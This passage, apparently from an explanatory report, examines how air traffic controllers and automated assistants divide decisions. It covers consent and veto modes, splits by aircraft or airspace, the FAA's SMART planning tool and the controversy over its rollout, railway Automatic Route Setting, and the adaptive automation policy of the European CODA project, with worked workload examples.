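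Silence is also ambiguous, because the controller may have agreed or may have been talking to a pilot and missed the announcement. If she has 30 seconds to object and tasks take 15 seconds on average, the simple queue model from the earlier example predicts that about a third of the announcements would expire before she reached them when she is busy 67% of the time, and about 60% when she is busy 83% of the time. Real controllers would do better by looking first at whatever is about to expire, but their other work would then have to wait. Veto mode therefore gives the controller the least real control at peak traffic.

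Whether consent mode or veto mode is safer depends on what happens when the controller misses a message from the assistant. In consent mode, the assistant takes no action. This is harmless if it was suggesting a shorter route, but dangerous if two aircraft are converging. In veto mode, the assistant acts anyway, which helps if the conflict is real and the solution is good, but does harm if the assistant lacked an important fact, such as a promise the controller had just made to a pilot.

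Designers have so far tended to use veto mode for routine work. The European research project HAIKU includes a digital assistant for remote towers, where controllers manage an airport from another site. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, the assistant takes over repetitive tasks and can carry out certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. The controller monitors the traffic and intervenes when something unusual happens, such as a pilot abandoning a landing or an aircraft failing to leave the runway.

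The paper's more detailed account of a tower assistant covers the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, the recommender for runway order described earlier. When it suggests a new order, the change takes effect if the controller does nothing for a short time, so the assistant does more than recommend. The stakes seem modest because the change is to the planned order on the screen and not directly to an aircraft's path. But the paper assigns the assistant to EASA's level 2A, where the user directs the decisions, and a controller who does nothing directs them only weakly.

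In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for CODA, another European project. CODA's strongest mode is "initiate-and-notify with veto", and its rules limit the automation to supportive functions.

*Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung* (Diedrich, 2026), a student thesis at DLR, describes three modes for ARGOS, Maastricht's planned system, none of them a veto mode. In the first, ARGOS only advises. In the second, it also handles simple flights by data link after the controller consents. In the third, it controls traffic without supervision, but this mode is for sectors with little traffic, for example at night, and isn't meant for peaks.

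### Splitting by task

The arrangements described so far mostly concern a single action. Designers also have to decide which actions to assign to the assistant, and they can divide them by task, aircraft or airspace.

In a split by task, the assistant might transfer every flight to the next sector's frequency while the controller does everything else. This division is easy to remember and keeps the controller involved with every aircraft. Before their simulation, the six Maastricht controllers were generally willing to share or hand over routine tasks and long-term planning, but preferred to keep short-term tactical actions.

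The disadvantage is that two parties act on the same aircraft, which brings back the serial work that de Rooij and colleagues criticise. It can also make it unclear who is in control. Diedrich compared several ways for a digital controller to return aircraft to a human, and found no advantage in letting the two share control of one aircraft.

### Splitting by aircraft

DLR's digital controller, DIRC (Digital Interactive Reliable Controller), instructs the flights it can handle, and the human controller takes all the others.

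Gerdes and colleagues plan to introduce DIRC in three stages. In the first, an executive controller and a planner work as they do now, with better tools. In the second, a single controller takes over both roles, and software finds conflicts and generates possible solutions. In the last, DIRC joins this controller and handles the simpler work.

In that stage, software continually compares each aircraft's position with its planned path. If the two differ significantly, the software alerts the controller and checks for conflicts. If it finds one, it calculates a new path, converts the path into timed commands and sends each command to the aircraft when due. The system must inform the controller of every action. *Empowering Human-AI Collaboration in Air Traffic Control through Smart Interaction Design* describes an interface that Tyburzy, Jameel and colleagues (2024) developed for this purpose.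 It shows DIRC's aircraft and past commands on an additional display. It also has an area where DIRC can request approval or return an aircraft, and the controller can take control herself when necessary.

DIRC combines several of the arrangements in the table. It acts alone on some flights, needs consent for some actions and leaves the remaining flights to the human. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) calls DIRC a team member and reports simulations in which it and a human together handled up to 25% more traffic than a sector's maximum.

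A flight can become too difficult for the system while it is in the sector, for example because of a storm. All seven controllers in the workshop by Hunger and Theis expected the system to return an aircraft automatically in an emergency, or if it had difficulty solving a conflict. Asked when they would delegate an aircraft themselves, six chose routine work, six chose flights that were only passing through after a conflict had been solved, and one chose being overloaded. The group is small, but the answers suggest that controllers see delegation as a way to clear easy work rather than as help when they are overloaded.

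The hardest cases for this kind of split are mixed conflicts, between one aircraft under human control and one under the assistant's. In the Maastricht simulation, all six controllers paid less attention to the delegated flights, which were blue on the display, even though they knew they were still responsible for them. One controller did not notice a mixed conflict until the alarm sounded, and explained that the other aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft".

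There are two main ways to reduce the problem. One is to return both aircraft in a conflict to the controller at the same time, as Diedrich recommends. The other is to prevent mixed pairs by assigning flights that are likely to affect each other to the same party. In the final experiment of de Rooij's thesis, controllers preferred this second method to a simpler division by traffic flow, and it was slightly more efficient.

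### Splitting by airspace

A boundary in the airspace is the easiest division to see. The assistant controls all aircraft on one side and the human controls those on the other, so conflicts between an assistant-controlled aircraft and a human-controlled one occur mainly near the boundary.

In their study of DIRC's interface, Böhm and colleagues set the boundary between DIRC and the human controller at flight level 365, or about 36,500 feet. DIRC guided all aircraft above this level and involved the controller only when it could not solve a situation or when it was guiding an aircraft below the boundary. Participants generally liked the clear division, but complained that a hard boundary was complicated and unnecessary when the controller had to act quickly, as in an emergency.

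For example, suppose an airliner at 39,000 feet loses cabin pressure and descends at 6,000 feet a minute. It reaches the boundary after 25 seconds, barely longer than the participants needed to settle one request. The controller has to move other traffic out of the way of an aircraft she has not been following, and having to establish who controls it would delay her.

Controllers also had mixed views on dividing the airspace laterally. Three of the six Maastricht controllers rejected giving the computer a whole sector, because they thought the decision to delegate should depend on the situation. Two saw some use for it when one sector was busy. One of them had worked with such a division and found it hard to handle a lone aircraft in an area that the computer otherwise controlled.

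Fixing in advance which flights the controller and the assistant each handle spares the controller from making that choice for every flight, which helps at peak traffic. But the traffic won't always suit a fixed division, and most of the difficult work may fall to the controller.

### SESAR's levels

SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, the plan of the European partnership for modernising air traffic management, combines several of these ideas. It has four levels above today's, each with its own role for the human:

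- **Level 1, enhanced decision-maker.** Automation shows the feasible options, and the human makes every decision.
- **Level 2, director.** Automation calculates the best solution. The human evaluates it, improves it if necessary and has the final say.
- **Level 3, supervisor.** The human decides which tasks or situations the automation handles, for example which aircraft it guides, and can override it.
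- **Level 4, safeguarder.** The system runs by itself under human supervision. When it risks leaving the conditions it was designed for, it suggests returning to level 3 or lower.

Between levels 2 and 3, the plan moves from dividing each decision between the controller and the assistant to dividing the traffic between them. This changes how they work together as well as how much is automated, although the levels are numbered as if it were just another step.

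Under the roadmap, Europe would still be at level 0 in 2030, then reach level 2 by 2035 and level 4 for certain phases of flight by 2045. The roadmap gives no date for level 3, which is closest to DIRC. Level 4 depends on the traffic staying within set limits, so complex peak traffic is one of the likelier reasons for the system to propose handing work back to the controller.

### Three conflicts in two minutes

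Consider again the executive who handles 50 aircraft an hour and has ten in her sector. Routine work fills 83% of her time, which leaves 20 seconds free in any two minutes. In one such period, the software detects three conflicts:

- At the start, two aircraft in level flight on crossing routes, eight minutes before they lose separation.
- After 40 seconds, a climbing aircraft that will meet another one in four minutes.
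- After 90 seconds, a fast aircraft catching up with a slower one on the same route, with six minutes to go.

The controller takes 45 seconds to solve each conflict by hand and 19 seconds to check a solution from the assistant. The assistant would stop the climb at 34,000 feet, but a pilot has just told the controller about severe turbulence at that altitude, and the assistant does not have that report.

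| Arrangement | What she must notice | What she must decide | Time needed | Time free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | Three conflicts | Three solutions | 135 s | 20 s |
| Consent mode | Three requests | Whether to approve each one, and in what order | 57 s, plus any correction | 20 s |
| Veto mode, 30-second limit | Three announcements | Whether to stop any of them | 0 s if she checks none, 57 s if she checks all | 20 s |
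| Split by aircraft, one mixed conflict | Two conflicts | Two solutions | 90 s | 60 s |
| Split by aircraft, no mixed conflict | One conflict | One solution | 45 s | 60 s |

In consent mode, the controller is at least 37 seconds short, so some of her work has to wait. The climb involves the most urgent conflict, but its request came second. If she takes the requests in order, she reaches it later than she should. She then sees the problem with 34,000 feet, declines the request and stops the aircraft at 33,000 instead. The delay is tolerable with four minutes left, but might not be with 90 seconds.

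In veto mode, the assistant solves the crossing and catching-up conflicts well without help, but the controller can't know this without checking. Suppose she starts talking to a pilot 5 seconds before the announcement about the climb appears and finishes with 5 seconds left to veto it. If she vetoes it by reflex, she has to solve the conflict herself. If she does nothing, the aircraft stops at 34,000 feet, safely separated but in severe turbulence, and its pilot asks for another level.

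In the split by aircraft, the assistant controls four of the ten, including both aircraft in the crossing conflict. The controller has less routine work and is busy only half the time, so she has 60 seconds free. An assistant in consent or veto mode could also take over routine work, and would then compare better with this split. She controls both the climbing aircraft and the one it would meet, so she chooses 33,000 feet straight away. But in the catching-up conflict, she controls the fast aircraft and the assistant controls the slow one. If the rules leave mixed conflicts to the human, she has to notice an aircraft she has hardly been watching, and she is 30 seconds short.

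If the assistant's four aircraft had been the crossing pair and the pair on the same route, the controller would have had only the climb to handle, with 15 seconds to spare. But a person or an algorithm would have had to predict before the peak which aircraft would meet.

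## What do assistants in today's control rooms already decide?

Software already predicts where traffic will build up, though on a coarser scale than pairs of aircraft. Some tools do this hours before a peak, which lets managers move flights so that fewer arrive at once. Others work on the controller's screen during the peak, when she has minutes or seconds to use the information.

### Moving flights before the peak

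The FAA's new AI system, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), is a planning tool. It began limited operation on 21 September 2026 at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington, the three large airports around Washington. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that Air Space Intelligence built it under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. The contract also covers a replacement for the FAA's ageing traffic flow software, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*.

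SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. It uses them to predict demand and weather problems hours, days or weeks ahead, and recommends routes and departure times. In its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the FAA calls it a "planning layer" and promises that it will identify conflicts early. By "conflicts", the FAA seems to mean clashing plans, such as more flights heading for an airport than it can accept, rather than predicted losses of separation.

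Planning can help because traffic can stay within an hourly limit and still peak for a few minutes. A Senate Commerce Committee transcript (2026) records a complaint that flights at Reagan National do this, bunching around the top of the hour. Suppose an airport accepts 60 flights an hour, or 10 every 10 minutes on average. If airlines schedule 25 of the 60 in one 10-minute stretch and spread the rest evenly, they stay within the limit, but flights arrive at a rate of 150 an hour during that stretch. Moving 15 of the 25 evenly into the other 50 minutes would bring every stretch to 10 without cancelling a flight.

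A SMART recommendation passes through three groups of people before it can affect a flight. According to Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026), FAA specialists in Washington check the data and send recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to local facilities, whose managers decide whether to apply them. This form of consent mode can work when the peak is hours away, but a controller with a conflict four minutes ahead couldn't use it.

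These recommendations go to traffic managers, who oversee the flow across many sectors and decide which flights to delay or reroute, rather than to the controllers who separate aircraft. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said, "This is not about automating air traffic control," and described the aim as optimising the whole airspace. The division makes sense because deciding to hold a departure for 10 minutes requires a view of the whole network and leaves time to reconsider, while deciding to stop a climb depends on what is happening in one sector now, including what a pilot has just said on the radio.

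Controllers still have to handle whatever traffic the plan produces, so SMART can affect their work without appearing on their screens. FedScoop reported at the launch that the tool was meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, but according to the FAA's fact sheet, SMART also helps controllers keep aircraft safely separated. It could do so indirectly by lowering traffic peaks.

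### Beyer's objections and the union's absence

On the day the FAA launched its AI system SMART, U.S. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for its suspension. In *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), he objected that the agency was using his constituents as "guinea pigs". He had heard that controllers had no say in the design and no training before the launch, and that the system could adjust schedules and perhaps routes. He wanted controllers' feedback and independently verified stress tests first.

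Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy dismissed this as "complete stupidity" in a television interview quoted in Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*. But *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that by 2 October Beyer was describing "a good conversation" with FAA administrator Bryan Bedford that had eased some of his worries.

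But a week later Beyer helped lead a letter in which more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause SMART until it answered their questions about testing, implementation and oversight. According to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee then asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate.

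On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Another 24 House Democrats signed a letter dated 24 November asking what data had justified the move. At a hearing on 1 December, Bedford said the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines and had expanded it because they and others wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region. When a congressman asked which benchmarks would show the tool was ready, Bedford cited a safety officer embedded in the project and SMART's separation from controllers' systems but named no benchmark, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

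Beyer overstated the danger when he said the system held lives in its hands, because SMART doesn't give instructions to aircraft. But his request for evidence was reasonable, and the FAA has not publicly met it.

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, took neither side. In a statement quoted in NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, it said that it had not been involved in SMART's "design, testing, or implementation" and therefore could not speak to its effect on the workforce. The union's lack of involvement matters less for a planning tool than it would for one on the controller's screen. Still, the FAA could have asked controllers, who know which reroutes merely move a problem into the next sector.

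Air Space Intelligence had faced doubts before, from dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, who plan flights from the ground and use a similar product from the company. Bret Peyton of the airline said in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that it took a while to convince the dispatchers that the product was a decision aid and wouldn't "run rogue".

### SMART's results so far

The FAA said that by 10 November SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. Over 50 days, that is three or four flights a day, with total savings of 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* describes the agency's showcase example, a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes, more than four times the average.

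These figures are hard to interpret. As Infobae points out, the FAA didn't explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with, and its announcement omitted how often local facilities accepted a recommendation. We also can't tell from savings per flight whether any controller's busiest 10 minutes became easier. To show that, the FAA would need to publish traffic counts by sector over short intervals, with and without SMART's changes. Three or four reroutes a day probably wouldn't make a visible difference in those counts.

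Bedford gave a more promising example at the December hearing. A storm had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert. He said SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find routes around the storm, which is plausible but hypothetical.

Three days after the national expansion, a failure in the FAA's network stopped flights across the country for nearly five hours. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the platform doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that Bedford traced the failure to a contractor who forced through the installation of a router on a faulty line.

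### Tools on the controller's screen

Once the traffic has arrived, controllers in many centres have three kinds of help, all much older than SMART.

| Tool | How far ahead it looks | What the software settles | What the controller decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival manager | About 20 minutes to an hour | A proposed landing order and a target time for each aircraft | Whether to keep the order, and how each aircraft will meet its time |
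| Medium-term conflict detection | Up to about 20 minutes | Which pairs of aircraft to list as possible conflicts | Whether a conflict needs action, which aircraft to move, how and when |
| Short-term conflict alert | Up to about 2 minutes | When to sound the alarm | Whether the danger is real, and what to do at once |

Short-term conflict alert, the conflict alarm discussed earlier, decides only whether to interrupt the controller, because international procedures require her to assess the situation without delay and act if necessary. The alarm can also sound unnecessarily. If the software has no access to cleared altitudes, it may predict that a climbing aircraft will pass through another's level, even though the pilot has been instructed to stop 1,000 feet below it.

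When the alarm sounds, the controller may have little left to decide. In the Washington collision, the alarm was audible about 20 seconds before impact, while the controller was asking the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner.

Medium-term conflict detection uses flight plans, wind forecasts and the altitudes that controllers have entered to list pairs of aircraft that may later come too close. This gives the controller time to choose a response. Britain's Swanwick centre has used such a system, iFACTS, since 2011. It predicts conflicts up to 18 minutes ahead and lets a controller check on screen whether an instruction would create another conflict before giving it to the pilot.

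The accuracy of the predictions depends on what controllers enter. If a controller tells a pilot to stop at 33,000 feet but forgets to enter the altitude, the software will keep predicting from the old one. Making these entries adds a little work on every flight, and at a peak it takes time that controllers also need for the radio. The list also influences controllers more than its modest role suggests, because a busy controller may look first, or only, at the pairs on it.

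Arrival managers, the software that sequences landings, come closest to making a decision. Suppose three aircraft would reach the runway at 12:00:00, 12:00:40 and 12:01:00, and the airport needs 90 seconds between landings. The software keeps them in that order and sets target times of 12:00:00, 12:01:30 and 12:03:00, so the second aircraft needs a delay of 50 seconds and the third needs 2 minutes. The controller sees these delays on her display and decides whether to slow each delayed aircraft down, turn it onto a longer path or put it in a holding pattern.

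She or a colleague can change the order too, for instance to bring in an aircraft with a sick passenger sooner. If nobody does, the software's order stands, as it would in veto mode, although the controller still carries out every instruction herself. Changing the order also becomes harder as the aircraft get nearer, since several controllers may already be working towards the target times. Many systems therefore freeze the sequence at a set point.

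An arrival manager can also flatten a small peak. If it predicts well in advance that 20 aircraft will arrive when the runway can take 15, controllers in distant sectors can slow some of them in cruise. The delay is the same, but fewer aircraft circle in the busy airspace near the airport. This moves some of the work to the distant sectors, so it helps only if controllers there have time for it.

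### How far ARGOS has come

None of these three tools gives instructions to aircraft on its own. EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre wants to go further with ARGOS, the planned system described earlier. The *ARGOS Factsheet* presents it as a vision for the centre's next generation of software. Current aids only detect conflicts, while ARGOS would show the controller all the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones, and carry some out by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic.

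ARGOS still appears to be in development. Diedrich described it as a plan in 2026, and the closest thing to a test of the idea is a simulation that de Rooij and colleagues ran with Maastricht controllers. The simulation used a stand-in for the software, so it can show how controllers share traffic but not how well ARGOS itself would separate aircraft.

Maastricht's choice of quiet traffic for the unsupervised mode is sensible, because fewer pairs of aircraft could conflict and there is more room to correct a mistake. But the first live evidence may then come from nights and be of little use for judging how the mode would perform at peak traffic.

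### Trains that get their routes automatically

Railways have let software act on live traffic for decades. A signaller, the railway's equivalent of a controller, gives a train its route by setting the points (the movable rails at a junction) and clearing the signals along the way. In Britain, Automatic Route Setting (ARS) has done much of this work since the 1980s. It compares each train's position with the timetable and sets the next section of route when the train needs it. If two trains need the same junction at the same time, ARS estimates the delays each order would cause and chooses which train goes first.

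Automatic Route Setting (ARS) sets train routes without the signaller's approval and shows the result on the display, which puts it at about level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation. Air traffic control has nothing comparable in routine use for keeping aircraft separated. Railways can accept this level of automation mainly because of the interlocking, a separate safety system that blocks any route that would conflict with one already set. ARS can send the wrong train first and delay both, but the interlocking stops it from routing them into each other.

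*Development of Design Principles for Automated Systems in Transport Control* (2012), by the human factors researcher Nora Balfe and colleagues, reports interviews with 10 signallers who used ARS. The signallers generally had a poor understanding of how ARS reached its decisions and often couldn't predict what it would do, but they had found ways to work with it, most of which were successful. Balfe and colleagues used the interviews and earlier research to draw up 12 principles for designing automation that cooperates better with its users.

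*Impact of Automation*, an experiment published in 2015, compared three levels of automation in normal and disrupted traffic. At the lowest level, signallers set every route themselves. At the middle level, trains followed predefined paths. At the highest, software set routes from the timetable, as ARS does. Signallers reported less workload at each higher level, including during disruption. Their performance varied least from person to person at the highest level.

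This is good evidence that automation can help when traffic gets difficult, contrary to the common suspicion that it only makes easy work easier. But the middle level of automation brought much of the benefit, potentially with lower cost and complexity. Predefined paths are also easier to predict than an algorithm that weighs delays, which matters given what the interviews found. The result may not carry over to every real disruption, since an experimenter has to choose one that fits into a session, while a real one can last for hours and make the whole timetable useless.

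For the third study, *Understanding Is Key* (2018), Balfe, Sarah Sharples and John Wilson observed experienced signallers for 90 minutes each at four signalling centres. They sorted what they saw into five categories and compared this with the signallers' answers to a questionnaire about trust. Signallers behaved quite differently even when conditions at their workstations were very similar. Some intervened often, while others spent more time on things unrelated to signalling. These groups also differed on some aspects of trust, most strongly on how well they felt they understood the automation.

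Laboratory studies had mostly found that trust depends on how reliable and competent the automation is. The difference may come from experience, since people in a laboratory meet a new system and look for mistakes, while these signallers had worked with ARS for a long time and already knew roughly how good it was. However, the study can't establish causation. Understanding ARS may change how signallers intervene, but they may also have come to understand it by intervening often.

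### When the timetable no longer fits

The main weakness of ARS is its dependence on the timetable, which causes problems during disruption. Suppose a train breaks down at platform 2. Unless someone changes the plan, ARS may try to bring the next train for platform 2 up to the last signal before the station, where it waits and blocks the junction for trains to the other platforms. The station then comes to a halt, even though each step was safe.

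The signaller can prevent this in several ways. They can take the train out of ARS and route it by hand, switch ARS off for part of the area, or place a reminder on a signal or section of track so that ARS won't set a route there. They can also amend the timetable, which ARS will then follow. This is the best solution if the disruption lasts, but it takes time, and perhaps nobody knows yet when the broken-down train will move.

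Signallers also need to act early. Once a train is close to a cleared signal, they can't quickly change its route, because the interlocking keeps the points locked for a minute or more after a cancellation in case the driver can't stop in time. They therefore have to predict what ARS is about to do, which those in the interviews found difficult. Switching ARS off removes the uncertainty but leaves them to set all the routine routes themselves at the busiest moment, so it is often better to block it only where its plan is wrong.

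### Faster decisions on the power grid

In a power grid control room, whether software acts alone can depend on how quickly a decision is needed. Supply and demand have to match from second to second, so software called automatic generation control adjusts the output of selected power stations every few seconds without human approval. Over longer periods, other software calculates the cheapest safe output for each station. At PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, this happens about every five minutes, and a human dispatcher approves a solution before the instructions go out.

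The dispatcher can realistically approve or reject a five-minute plan, but not corrections every few seconds. In the faster loop, people control only its limits and whether to switch it off. Neither program resembles the AI agents that researchers now test. RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, has organised competitions in which such agents keep a simulated network from overloading. In 2021 it also scored them on whether they warned a human operator before they ran into trouble. These results come from simulations, so they are evidence of what the agents can do, but not yet of how operators would work with them.

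The consequences of a wrong action differ greatly between these settings. A signaller can usually hold a train at a red signal while working out what to do, which causes a delay that may spread down the line. A grid operator can't hold electricity in the same way, but can disconnect some customers to protect the rest. If that comes too late, failures can cascade, as in August 2003, when about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, most of them within minutes. Aircraft can't stop, and those circling in a holding pattern still burn fuel and need separation. Air traffic control also has no equivalent of railway interlocking to block an unsafe instruction from a controller or an assistant before it reaches the pilot. The collision-avoidance equipment on most airliners acts only in the last minute or so, after separation has begun to fail. An assistant that instructs aircraft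 at peak traffic would therefore need to be right far more often than ARS does.

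## Who or what should decide when the assistant takes on more work?

Railway signallers decide when to take a train out of Automatic Route Setting, often during a disruption. Researchers call this adaptable automation because the human changes who does what. In adaptive automation, the system reassigns the work as conditions change.

Suppose the executive controller's traffic rises from 40 aircraft an hour to 50, so that she is busy for 83% of the hour. With an adaptable assistant, she has to notice that she needs help, choose some work and hand it over while she is this busy. But she knows exactly what she has handed over, and she can keep an aircraft for a reason that isn't in the software's data, such as a promise to its pilot. With an adaptive assistant, software detects the rise and takes over some of the work. She doesn't have to decide, but she may turn to an aircraft and find that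 the assistant is already dealing with it.

People under pressure often don't ask for help in time, which is the main argument for adaptive automation. The Washington controller thought about asking for a second person, then didn't because the load briefly dipped. Software that also predicted the next few minutes of traffic might have handled that dip better.

### Clumsy automation

In the late 1980s, the human factors researcher Earl Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for systems that reduce workload when it is already low and increase it when it is high. He was studying airliners with computerised cockpits. The flight management computer can follow a programmed route for hours of cruise with little attention from the crew. But if air traffic control changes the runway ten minutes before landing, one of the pilots has to reprogram it while both are busy preparing to land.

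An adaptable assistant can easily be clumsy in this way. Suppose that handing over a flight takes the controller 10 seconds and that the flight would otherwise need 60 seconds of her time. If she hands it over as it enters the sector, she saves 50 seconds. If she waits until she feels overloaded, the flight may need only another 15 seconds of work, so she saves 5. Delegating saves the most time when she does it early, but that is when she has the least reason to think about it.

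Adaptive automation doesn't remove the problem if the controller has to check every change the system makes, because she then has to find out which tasks the assistant has taken instead of delegating them herself.

### What CODA may take over

The European project CODA has published an unusually detailed policy for adaptive automation. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which funds it, describes an assistant that could raise the level of automation, turn on more AI tools or request that a sector be split. A request to split would have been useful in Washington, where nobody decided to separate the two positions.

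The policy published by Veyrié and colleagues restricts the assistant, also called CODA, to support tasks that do not directly affect the separation between aircraft, that have limited consequences, and that the controller can interrupt and reverse. Examples are making a routine change to a transponder code (the number that identifies an aircraft on radar), assigning a standard arrival route, and preparing to hand an aircraft over to the next sector.

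The policy forbids delegating separation in any form. The controller keeps conflict detection, conflict resolution, holding instructions and emergencies, as well as any turn, climb or speed change used to keep aircraft apart. Whether CODA may help with an instruction therefore depends on the instruction's purpose. CODA may support a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but not one that maintains separation. It may suggest a conflict-free direct route to shorten a flight, but not a direct route to solve a conflict. It also may not take over tasks for any flight in a detected or suspected conflict.

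These limits are sensible, but they mean the assistant can help least when traffic is most complicated. Suppose CODA could take over 15 of the 60 seconds of work on each flight, and the controller needed 5 seconds to read each notification. At 50 flights an hour, she would save 500 seconds, or about 8 minutes. If 10 of the flights were in conflicts, the saving would fall to 400 seconds, while the conflicts would add 450 seconds of work at 45 seconds each.

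Even this may overstate how much work CODA takes off the controller. When CODA "takes over" a task in the prototype, the task moves to CODA's side of a display, and CODA manages it there. Taking over a task doesn't authorise CODA to give pilots unrestricted instructions, so the controller might still have to make some of the radio calls.

### How the policy chooses a mode

CODA has three modes. In Manual, it monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, a consent mode, it recommends taking over a task. In Proactive-Strong, a veto mode, it starts to take over the task and notifies the controller.

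Three indices determine the mode:

- **Traffic (T)** covers the number of aircraft and how complex their movements are.
- **Task load (L)** covers pending and recent tasks, such as handovers and code changes.
- **Mental state (M)** is an estimate of how much support the controller needs, based on signals such as brain activity, heart activity and eye movements.

Each index has a level of 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), both for now and for a short time ahead. CODA combines the two into a score:

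S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p

X stands for T, L or M, X_c is its current level, and X_p is its predicted level. The weights w_c and w_p add up to 1, so a larger w_p makes the system respond more to the forecast. The highest of the three scores then determines the mode.

CODA moves up a mode when this highest score reaches a threshold and stays there for a minimum time. It moves down only when the score falls to a separate threshold and stays there, usually for longer. Without these safeguards, a score hovering around a single threshold could change the mode every few seconds. CODA can enter Proactive-Strong only when its estimate of the controller's mental state is reliable enough.

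Six levels, each from 1 to 3, give 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations. Veyrié and colleagues also trained a small decision tree to make the policy easier to inspect. It sorts the combinations into cases for more automation, less automation or no change. Each path through the tree has at most four yes-or-no tests, so there can be no more than 16 outcomes. The tree can also provide a short reason for a change, such as high traffic. To check whether people found such changes appropriate, the project collected 215 judgements from its own partners, students and expert controllers.

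### A peak under the policy

Veyrié and colleagues don't publish weights or thresholds, so this example uses invented values that meet the constraints they set. Both weights are 0.5.

| Change of mode | Highest score | For at least |
|---|---|---|
| Manual to Proactive-Light | 2.0 or more | 1 minute |
| Proactive-Light to Proactive-Strong | 2.5 or more, with a reliable mental-state estimate | 1 minute |
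| Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light | 2.0 or less | 3 minutes |
| Proactive-Light to Manual | 1.5 or less | 3 minutes |

In the next table, each cell for an index gives the current level, the predicted level and the resulting score. The levels hold until the next row.

| Time | Traffic | Task load | Mental state | Highest score | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 1, 1 → 1.0 | 1, 1 → 1.0 | 1, 1 → 1.0 | 1.0 | Manual |
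| 10:05 | 1, 3 → 2.0 | 1, 2 → 1.5 | 1, 1 → 1.0 | 2.0 | Proactive-Light from 10:06 |
| 10:10 | 2, 3 → 2.5 | 2, 2 → 2.0 | 1, 2 → 1.5 | 2.5 | Proactive-Strong from 10:11 |
| 10:15 | 3, 3 → 3.0 | 3, 3 → 3.0 | 2, 3 → 2.5 | 3.0 | Proactive-Strong |
| 10:20 | 3, 1 → 2.0 | 2, 2 → 2.0 | 3, 2 → 2.5 | 2.5 | Proactive-Strong |
| 10:25 | 2, 1 → 1.5 | 2, 1 → 1.5 | 2, 2 → 2.0 | 2.0 | Proactive-Light from 10:28 |
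| 10:30 | 1, 1 → 1.0 | 1, 1 → 1.0 | 1, 1 → 1.0 | 1.0 | Manual from 10:33 |

Because CODA uses a forecast, it starts offering help at 10:06, while traffic is still light and the controller has time to consider the offers. If it used only current levels, both steps up would come five minutes later, and Proactive-Strong would start after the peak had arrived.

The mental-state index matters most after the peak. At 10:20 the traffic and task scores have both dropped to 2.0, which would let CODA start reducing its help. CODA keeps helping because the controller is still strained.

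### When one score is enough

Because the policy uses the highest score, a single index can change the mode. In the example, traffic alone triggers Proactive-Strong at 10:11, although the controller's current mental state is at the lowest level. CODA needs a reliable estimate of her mental state to make this change, but the estimate doesn't have to show strain.

A high mental-state score can also be enough on its own to trigger a takeover. For example, in a quiet night sector, traffic and task load might both be at 1 while the system rates the controller's mental state at 3 because she is drowsy. The highest score is 3.0, so within a couple of minutes CODA could start taking over the little work she has. This is probably the wrong response if she is drowsy because she has too little to do.

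Veyrié and colleagues seem to want to avoid this. In their description of the indices, mental state supports a step up only when traffic or task load does too, and traffic justifies the strongest mode only when task load is also high, but the formula includes neither condition.

MINIMA, an earlier European project, gave controllers more to do when their attention dropped. Its *Evaluation Results* describe a highly automated arrival management system that activated tasks for the controller according to signals such as brain activity. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, also used brain signals to counter the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who only watches automation loses awareness and readiness. An exhausted controller may need less work and a bored one more, but a single index of "support need" can't distinguish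 between them.

One remedy would be to use the second-highest score, so that at least two indices have to agree. This would reduce false triggers, and the drowsy controller would keep her work, but help would be slower. In the worked example, each step up would come five minutes later, and Proactive-Strong would end five minutes sooner, while the controller was still strained.

### Losing the mental-state estimate

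An electrode could slip at the height of the peak, leaving CODA without a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. Veyrié and colleagues write that the system should then use only traffic and task load, and either limit itself to Proactive-Light or stay in Manual, depending on the safety policy. In their example of the system at work, it can still recommend tasks in Proactive-Light without the estimate.

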